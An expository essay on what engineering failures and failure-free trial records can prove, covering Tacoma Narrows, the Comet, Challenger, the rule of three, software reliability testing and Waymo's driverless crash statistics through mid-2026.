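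The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, the only bridge this slender ever put into service, was open for four months. Its deck heaved up and down in the wind even during construction, so people nicknamed it Galloping Gertie. Hardly anyone thought the motion was dangerous. On the morning of 7 November 1940, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, the deck suddenly stopped heaving and started to twist, tilting 45 degrees one way and then the other. Most of the main span fell into the water about an hour later, but nobody died.

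Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, reported to the federal government that the bridge was well designed for static forces, including wind. They blamed its extreme flexibility, and pointed out that the usual standards of stiffness do not necessarily apply to forces that change with the motion. Engineers still disagree about parts of the explanation, but a simplified equation for the twisting shows what the designers left out:

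I × θ″ + (c − a) × θ′ + k × θ = 0

θ is the angle of the deck, θ′ is how fast it is turning and θ″ is how fast that speed is changing. I is the deck's inertia, k is its stiffness and c is the friction that damps the motion. The new term is a. On a deck of this shape, twisting changes the flow of air, and above a certain wind speed the air pushes the deck further in the direction it is already turning. While a is smaller than c, the twisting dies away. Once a exceeds c, each twist is larger than the last, even in a steady wind. A static calculation checks only whether k is large enough, so it can pass a bridge that will tear itself apart.

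The replacement Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1950 with open trusses 33 feet deep and road gratings that let the wind through (STRUCTURE magazine, 2022). The federal government now requires a wind-tunnel test of a model before it helps pay for a bridge. Ammann, a leading bridge designer, wrote after the collapse that a structure of unprecedented size raises problems for which "neither theory nor practical experience furnish an adequate guide".

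### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. It flew at over 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold in about 50% more pressure than usual. The cabin was pressurized and depressurized on every flight. Metal can eventually crack under a repeated load, even if it could bear the same load indefinitely when held constant. This is called fatigue, and it takes fewer repetitions when the stress is higher.

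Nearly everything known about what followed comes from the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). De Havilland knew it was going "outside the range of previous experience" and tested the cabin unusually hard. British rules required a design strength of 2P, where P is the normal working pressure. The company designed for more than that and inflated sections of the cabin to 2P. Both the company and the regulator believed that a cabin which survived 2P undamaged would not fail from fatigue at P.

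Doubts about that belief arose in mid-1952, soon after passenger service began. In 1953 de Havilland inflated the front section it had already tested to about P another 16,000 times. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after 18,000 inflations, including those in earlier tests. The company regarded 18,000 as an ample margin because it was aiming for about 10,000 flights over ten years.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), stopped its Comet services, and a committee of engineers from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator listed everything that might have gone wrong. They considered fire the most likely cause and modified the aircraft accordingly. They gave little weight to fatigue in the cabin because of the 18,000 inflations. Comets resumed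 service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another one crashed near Naples after only 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, then put a complete Comet into a tank of water. With water instead of air in the cabin, a rupture would not be explosive and would leave evidence. The engineers raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights, flexed the wings to imitate gusts, and increased the pressure by a third about every 1,000 cycles. The aircraft had made 1,230 real flights, and its cabin split from the corner of a window after another 1,830 simulated ones, or 3,060 in all. Wreckage from the sea off Elba showed the same kind of failure, beginning at a window in the roof.

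De Havilland's test cabin lasted six times as long as another of the same design. The inquiry's main explanation was that the company's earlier tests had made the cabin stronger. At P the stress near the corner of a window was probably over 40,000 pounds per square inch, far above the average the company had calculated for the area. At 2P it should have been over 80,000, well above the metal's ultimate strength of about 65,000, but instead of breaking, the metal at the corner stretched by an amount too small to see. The stretch remained when the pressure came off, and from then on the corner carried less stress at normal pressure. Passenger aircraft had never gone to 2P, so their corners still carried the full stress.

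Other differences may have added to the error. The test section had a stiff bulkhead near the windows, which changed the stresses in a way nobody could calculate. De Havilland also tested only one specimen. Under high stress, the longest-lived of several nominally identical structures may last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. Even without the stretching, a cabin that lasted 18,000 cycles could have come from a design whose weakest examples would fail after about 2,000. The regulator had already proposed allowing for this variation by testing at more than P, but de Havilland's 1953 test used roughly P.

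The Comet's flight record was no more help. Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours by April 1954, or nearly 9,000 flights at about the average length flown by the Elba aircraft. But those flights were spread across the fleet, and most were made by cabins that were still quite new. If nine aircraft make a thousand flights each, engineers learn very little about whether any of them will survive its two-thousandth flight.

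De Havilland switched to thicker skin and redesigned the windows. The regulator decided to require at least two test airframes for certain new types, one for steady loads and one for repeated loads, and to have complete cabins tested in tanks. Researchers also kept testing old Comets. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes pressure cycles on one of several fuselages set aside for these tests.

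### Does success lead designers too far?

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker proposed that the Tacoma Narrows collapse was part of a pattern. According to Brady's summary of their paper in *The 30-year failure cycle*, they examined 143 structural accidents and highlighted a series of bridge disasters: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and several box-girder bridges around 1970. In each case, engineers had used a type of bridge successfully for years and gradually made it longer or lighter. Some effect that had been unimportant in the early bridges grew with scale until it destroyed one. By then the designers had forgotten the assumptions behind their methods, so they did not notice when those assumptions stopped holding.

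The engineer and historian Henry Petroski developed this into a broader argument that engineers learn little from success. Every suspension bridge that stood up in the wind seemed to justify a slightly more slender one, although its survival was not a test of the next design. The Quebec Bridge fits this argument well. *How Engineers Lose Touch*, in Invention & Technology, explains that the bridge's designers took rules that had worked for ordinary columns and applied them to enormous ones that nobody had tested.

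The mechanism is convincing for these bridges, but five cases are not enough to show how often it operates. Sibly also chose them because they fit. American Scientist quotes his thesis as being mainly about failures "due to the extrapolation of existing design or construction procedures", so every case in his sample would involve extrapolation. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, assessed 23 major accidents and found that human errors were the main cause. That is compatible with Sibly and Walker's account, since forgetting an assumption is a human error, but human error also includes many mistakes unrelated to past success.

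A more serious gap is that nobody counted the extrapolations that worked. The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, had a main span nearly twice as long as any before it, and it is still standing. To estimate the risk of going beyond experience, an engineer would need to know how many such bridges were built as well as how many fell.

Sibly and Walker also noticed that their disasters were about 30 years apart, but offered this only as "a point for discussion". Petroski used the interval to predict that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically around 2000, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, but none did. He later counted London's Millennium Bridge as fitting the pattern, although it swayed alarmingly under pedestrians in 2000 but did not fall down. When a bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that it "might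 still be in the range", but later decided that it did not fit. A forecast this flexible does little to test the pattern, and the 30-year interval is probably a coincidence. The advice to look for effects that grow with scale is much better supported.

### Damage read as a margin of safety

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint had sealed imperfectly before. *Physics Today* reported that two NASA engineers had urged a redesign as early as 1977, and that by 1985 damage to the rings was appearing regularly. The rings had eroded severely during one launch at 53°F, and *Challenger* launched on a much colder morning.

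The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he attacked the way officials had used evidence from earlier flights. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring would not fail until a cut was one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the design did not allow for any erosion. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. The erosion had also varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so officials had no basis for expecting it to stop at a third the next time.

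Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The 24 flights before Challenger did little to show which estimate was right, because even with a 1% risk per flight, there was about a 79% chance that all of them would be safe. The condition of the O-rings was better evidence than the number of safe landings, and it supported the engineers.

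The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had mostly followed their own procedures, contrary to the popular view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. When they first found damage, they analysed it and judged it acceptable. That judgement became the standard for the next flight, so slightly worse damage seemed like a small step from what they had already approved. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her account is more worrying than Feynman's in one respect, because replacing reckless managers with careful ones would not necessarily have prevented it.

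The ship investigators had many cracks that had not sunk a ship, and they used them to find out what was wrong with the steel. NASA could have used the O-ring erosion in the booster joints on shuttle flights before Challenger in the same way, but it took the erosion as evidence that the joints could tolerate it.

### What made the lessons possible, and what they cost

There were thousands of boilers and ships, so an inspector could compare those that failed with those that didn't. There were too few bridges for this, so engineers tested scale models in wind tunnels. The Comet investigators had only one tank test, a few wrecks and what they already knew about fatigue.

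Investigators also needed the wreckage. The Navy recovered about 70% of the Elba aircraft, using underwater television to search the seabed. Almost nothing was recovered from the Naples crash, so the laboratory could say only that the same explanation appeared to apply. After each of these failures, engineers, insurers and governments could still change the rules. Shipyards could reinforce hulls that had not yet cracked, and BOAC could ground its remaining Comets.

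Boilers killed thousands of people over most of a century, the two Comet crashes killed 56, and the Tacoma Narrows collapse killed nobody. Some of those deaths were probably avoidable even with the knowledge of the time, which is the main objection to treating these cases as triumphs of learning by experience. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. In 1941 the engineer J. K. Finch reviewed the record and concluded, in a passage that WSDOT quotes, that such difficulties "had simply been forgotten". A. A. Griffith had published a theory of how cracks spread in glass in 1921, and a welded steel bridge at Hasselt, in Belgium, had broken apart in the cold in 1938. Researchers had studied metal fatigue for about a hundred years before the Comet flew. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that the government's lawyer opened the Comet inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's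 *No Highway*, a novel in which metal fatigue brings down an airliner.

The objection is strongest for Tacoma Narrows and *Challenger*, where the structure had shown visible problems and engineers had raised concerns. It is weaker for the ships, because Griffith's theory did not yet work for steel. Existing knowledge is also much easier to recognise as relevant after a failure. The engineer Joachim Scheer, quoted in the Happy Pontist's (2010) review of *Failed Bridges*, found "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation", because the calculations had usually left out the possibility that proved fatal.

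The Comet is the hardest case to judge. The inquiry found that de Havilland had followed good practice for its time and cleared it of blame. The company knew about fatigue and spent months in 1953 testing a cabin for it. But earlier tests had changed that cabin, and the company did not test one like those carrying passengers.

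## What a record of trials can prove

The 24 safe shuttle flights before *Challenger* were enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk of loss above about 12% per flight. They could not show whether the engineers or the managers had judged the risk correctly. When no trial has failed, this upper limit depends only on the number of trials, and it falls slowly as more are added.

### The rule of three

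Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability p, and that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the others. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set this expression equal to 0.05 and take the natural logarithm of both sides:

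n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Someone who has seen n trials and no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The rule of three is a poor approximation for small n and an excellent one for large n. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives for small medical studies. After two clean trials, the rule gives an impossible 150%, while the exact bound is 78%. After the accounting agent's 20 clean days of invoices, the rule gives 15% and the exact bound is 13.9%, so the manager's perfect tally is compatible with an agent that gets one day in eight wrong. Beyond 30 trials the two agree to the nearest percentage point, as *The First Positive* points out,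 and after 1,000 trials both round to 0.3%.

A record that includes failures is still useful, but each failure raises the bound. With one failure in n trials, where n is large, the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. The agent failed 3 of 20 trials at the half-day job, so the observed failure rate is 15% and the bound is 34%.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Drug regulators also require it for side effects that nobody saw in a drug's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 3,000 people take a new drug and none suffers liver failure, the drug may still cause it in one patient in a thousand.

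Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a record this clean would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true failure rate were above the bound. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the system is good. That probability also depends on how plausible a good system was before the trials.

### How far a car would have to drive

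*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, contains the best-known use of this calculation. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would need them to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

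Even a good car would probably fail this test. A car as safe as human drivers would cause an average of three deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance of passing, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Developers should therefore expect some deaths, and they will then have to estimate the death rate from the number of deaths.

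Counts of rare events vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the count. For 96 deaths that is nearly 10, and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, or 20% of the total. A developer therefore needs to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

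Showing that the cars are safer than people takes even longer, because the developer has to distinguish two similar rates. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars are 20% safer, a developer would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it with 95% confidence. If they are 5% safer, the figure is 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years. These figures treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

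Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before they release the cars. But a larger fleet needs less time, and 3,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in five months. A large public service can collect evidence that a small test fleet cannot, but its passengers and everyone else on the road then take part in the trial. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot schemes, and regulations that governments plan from the start to revise as evidence comes in.

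### Software that must almost never fail

Safety requirements in aviation are much stricter. The most often quoted requirement for an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They don't consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

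Although software does not wear out, it can have a failure rate because its failures are unpredictable. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time until somebody fixes the fault. But nobody knows when such an input will next arrive, as Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long a test of such software would take. Their target was one failure in a billion missions of ten hours each. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for a failure, and a single failure would give them only a very rough estimate of the software's reliability. By the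 rule of three, a test with no failures would have to last three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the software meets the target.

Engineers avoid the problem in hardware by installing several copies of a part, since copies with separate power supplies seldom break at the same moment. The software equivalent is to have three teams write the same program and let the system follow the majority. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers would then only need to measure the one-in-a-million failure rate of each version.

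The versions do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for all of them to handle. Engineers who want to know how often the versions fail together have to test the combined system, which takes as long as before.

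Trials can support more modest targets. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an example from the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software that shuts the reactor down was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and extensive tests after the reactor was licensed supported the claim.

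Aircraft software has no such proof. The industry's guidelines prescribe careful development practices but set no numerical targets for software errors. Littlewood objects that nobody has shown these practices are sufficient, but acknowledges that the service records of recent airliners have borne out the claims made for them. Testing could not have demonstrated those claims beforehand.

### Why fixing faults is not a shortcut

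Developers usually find and fix the cause of each failure, so the failure rate should fall over time. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extend it. Their users hope to show that a program has become reliable without having to test the final version for centuries.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of inputs after one fix, 11% after two, 0.26% after three, and 0.077% after six. A straight line on a logarithmic chart fits these figures fairly well, with each fix cutting the failure rate by about three-quarters.

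Although this looks like rapid progress, developers can't fix a fault until they have seen it, and the later faults rarely appear. Suppose that the program handles ten inputs a second. To meet the target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, it may fail on only about 3 inputs in 10^15, a level the line reaches after 23 fixes. By then, the 23rd fault would appear only once in about 10^14 inputs, or once every 340,000 years. For the experiment's five other programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures generously assume that the line continues far beyond the data.

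Frequent faults show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was about 70.

A fix can also introduce a fault that is more frequent or more dangerous than the one it removed. Most growth models assume that every fix works, or average out the bad ones. For critical systems, Littlewood suggests that the cautious course is to treat the corrected program as new and count only the trials since the last fix. A developer who updates a system every week would then restart the count every week, unless there were good reason to carry over some of the old evidence.

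### What people knew before the trials

The rule of three uses only the trial results. Engineers usually know more than that, and Bayes' theorem is the standard way to combine what they already knew with those results. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the trials, then updates those probabilities according to how likely the results would be at each rate.

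Littlewood and Strigini first work out what happens to an observer who begins in complete ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, this observer should give the system a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours but only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, the observer would need to have tested it for a billion hours without failure. To conclude from a feasible test that a system is extremely reliable, the observer must start with strong prior beliefs and have good reason to hold them.

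Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated how much such beliefs would help with cars. Suppose a developer designs a car to be 100 times safer than human drivers and, before any road testing, is 90% confident that it meets that goal. The developer has not said how the 90% is spread among failure rates that meet the goal, or the other 10% among rates that don't. If a statistician filled these gaps with a convenient curve and the record had few or no failures, the answer would depend heavily on the curve chosen.

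Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this choice by considering every prior that fits the stated belief and using the one that gives the least favourable answer. Here, the worst case puts the whole 90% on a car that only just meets the goal. The other 10% goes to a car very slightly worse than human drivers, because such a car is unacceptable but hard to expose. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

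odds after the trials = odds before × (chance of this record if the car is good / chance if it is bad)

Before the trials, the odds that the car is good are 9 to 1. Over 69 million miles, a good car has a 99.3% chance of causing no deaths and a bad one has a 47% chance, so a clean record multiplies the odds by about 2.1, to 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. The developer therefore needs 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million. If the developer had started with only 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, it would need 476 million clean miles to reach 95%.

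Most of the certainty in the favourable case comes from the developer's initial 90% confidence, and the driving only has to double the odds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a developer could justify such confidence by backing up the car's machine learning with a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, and verifying that system by conventional methods. Even so, 90% is a lot of confidence to have in a car that has not yet driven in public. The track record of the design method is unlikely to justify it either. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no other information gives its next product an 11 in 12 chance of success, but few methods have ten proven successes at this level of reliability. The trials also can't make the developer confident of a rate lower than the original goal, because the initial belief doesn't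 favour any lower rate.

Bishop and colleagues introduced this worst-case approach to test a habit they had noticed among engineers. An engineer who was 99% confident that a system failed less than once in 100,000 demands might claim only one in 1,000 and treat that as certain. That claim can still be too optimistic, because the remaining 1% could belong to a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand would then be slightly over 1 in 100, ten times the claimed figure. Failure-free trials can lower this probability, because a system that always fails would fail the first one.

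Some statisticians think this much caution is a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that people should put everything they know into the prior. A cautious figure can mislead when it is used in a further calculation. *The First Positive* considers a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 cases. If doctors use the upper bound on the false positive rate, 3 in 13,000, the first positive result has only a 1.7% chance of being correct, but if they assume the rate is zero, the chance is 100%. A doctor who relied on the upper bound might dismiss a real illness. The worst case seems a reasonable basis for deciding whether to release something dangerous, where the main concern is approving a bad system, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two risks, because exaggerating one makes the other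 look better than it is.

### When the assumptions fail

These calculations depend on assumptions about the trials, and independence is often the weakest. If the agent's 20 days of invoices all came from one supplier in one layout, they would be closer to a single trial than to 20, and the exact bound after a single trial without a failure is 95%. Failures also come in clusters. A car that drives into sudden bad weather may make several mistakes in a row, and a program whose memory is corrupted may keep failing until someone restarts it.

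Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examine how the bound on a system's failure rate changes when an assessor merely suspects that trials are correlated. In one example, where a system passes 100,000 tests, the 99% bound is about 1 in 21,000 if the assessor is sure the tests are independent. But if the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that successes and failures tend to cluster, the worst-case bound is 1 in 10.

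A doubt of 0.35% can do this because more testing doesn't reduce it. If the trials are perfectly correlated, 100,000 clean tests are no more surprising than one. But a good system that fails once in 100,000 runs has only a 37% chance of passing them all. As the clean record grows, it becomes more plausible that the tests were all easy, or that the program checking the answers was broken. Salako and Zhao show that beyond a certain point, further clean tests can lower a cautious assessor's confidence. A few failures would help, since they would show that the outcomes didn't have to be all the same. These are worst cases, and the loss of confidence is much smaller if the system might plausibly have no faults. But an assessor with 100,000 clean tests would probably gain more from checking how varied they were than from running another 100,000.

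The failure rate also has to stay constant. The Comet's flight record was misleading because most flights were made by planes whose cabins were too new to have cracked. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate changes as a system ages, engineers have to measure it separately at each age, which takes even more testing. Software doesn't age this way, but updates can change its failure rate. If half of 1,000 clean trials came before a major update, the bound for the current version is 0.6%, not 0.3%. Zhao and colleagues think a constant rate may be an acceptable approximation for a car if a simple safety system that never changes prevents most accidents. They warn, however, that a rate that has looked steady so far is not enough to justify the assumption.

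The bound also holds only if someone notices every failure. If checkers catch only a fraction d of failures, it becomes about 3 / (n × d), so it doubles if a clerk would spot only half the agent's mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Human crash rates, the benchmark for driverless cars, are also too low when crashes go unreported. One estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite would raise the human rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles to account for this. A driverless fleet that recorded all its crashes and had 250 over that distance would look worse than human drivers on the first figure and better on the second.

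Developers of driverless cars have also counted how often a safety driver takes over, and this number tends to fall as a car improves. But Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers who trust a car more may pay less attention and miss moments when they should take over. A drop in takeovers could therefore result from a better car or a less alert driver.

Finally, the conditions of use must match those of the trials. Littlewood writes that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Suppose the accounting agent mishandles 10% of invoices in foreign currencies and no others. If one invoice in 1,000 is in a foreign currency, the agent makes a mistake once in 10,000 invoices and has about a 74% chance of processing 3,000 without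 a mistake. If the office then takes on an importer and half the invoices are in foreign currencies, the same agent gets one in 20 wrong, even though its record was accurate for the old mix of work.

### Rare failures come last

The same hundred cars that need 12.5 years to produce evidence about deaths would need only a month to produce evidence about crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated the figures below for 95% confidence. The last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

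| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with no such event to show the cars are no worse | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Software faults vary even more widely in how often they appear. Littlewood reproduces data that Adams published in 1984 on nine IBM products. In each product, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. The most frequent faults each caused a failure about every 19 months, but they made up roughly 1% of faults or less. One customer would probably never encounter a particular fault of the rarest kind, but 5,000 customers running the same product would encounter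 it about once a year.

More serious failures must also be rarer to be acceptable. If one failure does a thousand times as much harm as another, it must happen a thousand times less often to do the same damage overall, and a developer needs a thousand times as many clean trials to show that it does. A developer could save time by estimating a car's death rate from its crash rate, using the human ratio of about 174 reported crashes per death, but this is reliable only if the car makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. If a car hardly ever scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian, its low crash rate would lead the developer to underestimate how often it will kill someone.

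## Self-driving cars and the limits found on public roads

Driverless cars have the fullest public record of trials of any AI system. Companies must report crashes to the US government, and the cars can be compared with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation about deaths. The record shows that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the same city streets, but nothing in it had indicated that they would repeatedly drive into closed freeway lanes.

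### Declaring where a car may drive

Before a company can offer driverless rides in California, it must declare the conditions its cars are designed for, such as road types, weather and speeds. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside this domain, so the domain is an imposed limit that the company builds into the car.

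The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the cars are safe enough. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the state's current rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. This mileage requirement is easy to meet. Human drivers on the streets Waymo uses have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. The test miles can reveal that a car is unsafe, but the state has to rely on the safety case and later experience to judge whether it is safe enough.

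Waymo's range has grown slowly. In 2018 it received California's first permit to test without a safety driver, which covered city streets, rural roads and 65 mph highways, day and night (Automotive Fleet, *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, 2018). But it began public freeway rides only in November 2025 (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). That month California also enlarged Waymo's permitted area, which had mainly consisted of the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles (CBS News). A year later, Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

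### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo regularly publishes updated crash figures online. Through June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 183 crashes instead of the 1,024 expected at the benchmark rate. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less frequent, with about 3 instead of 58. The figures count injuries to anyone involved, whoever was at fault.

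Waymo can easily count its own crashes, but it has to estimate the human crash rate it compares them with. It uses police crash records and estimates of total mileage for the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because counting crashes would bias the comparison against Waymo. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles.

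Next, Waymo adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which federal researchers estimate at 32% of the total. Finally, it gives more weight to human driving in the districts where its own cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and these were also 82% rarer. San Francisco strongly affects the total. It accounted for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, because its benchmark is more than three times that of Phoenix. In the other four areas combined, the reduction is about 73%.

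Waymo also breaks down the injury crashes by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
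| Secondary, after another collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of the overall improvement comes from intersections. Rear-end crashes fell much less, probably because a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the company's early test data, in which a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead only once, in a simulated collision after another vehicle had cut in and braked.

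### Who has checked the figures

Waymo's staff developed the method and chose the benchmark, so critics have good reason to want outside checks. Journals have reviewed and published the company's earlier analyses. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes overall. Waymo also publishes the crash list and mileage behind its results, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

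Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study, so the study is only partly independent.

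The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analyzed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers across four cities, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, one of the four, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they run to June 2026 and leave out crashes without injuries, so both findings could be right.

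Good results for Waymo are not evidence about other companies' cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crashes of all severities in San Francisco. It found 15.5 crashes per million miles for human Uber drivers, 14.1 for driverless Waymos and about 60 for cars from Cruise, a rival company. Waymo had only 14 crashes, too few to show whether its rate differed from that of the Uber drivers, but Cruise's rate was about four times as high as either.

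### Injuries and deaths

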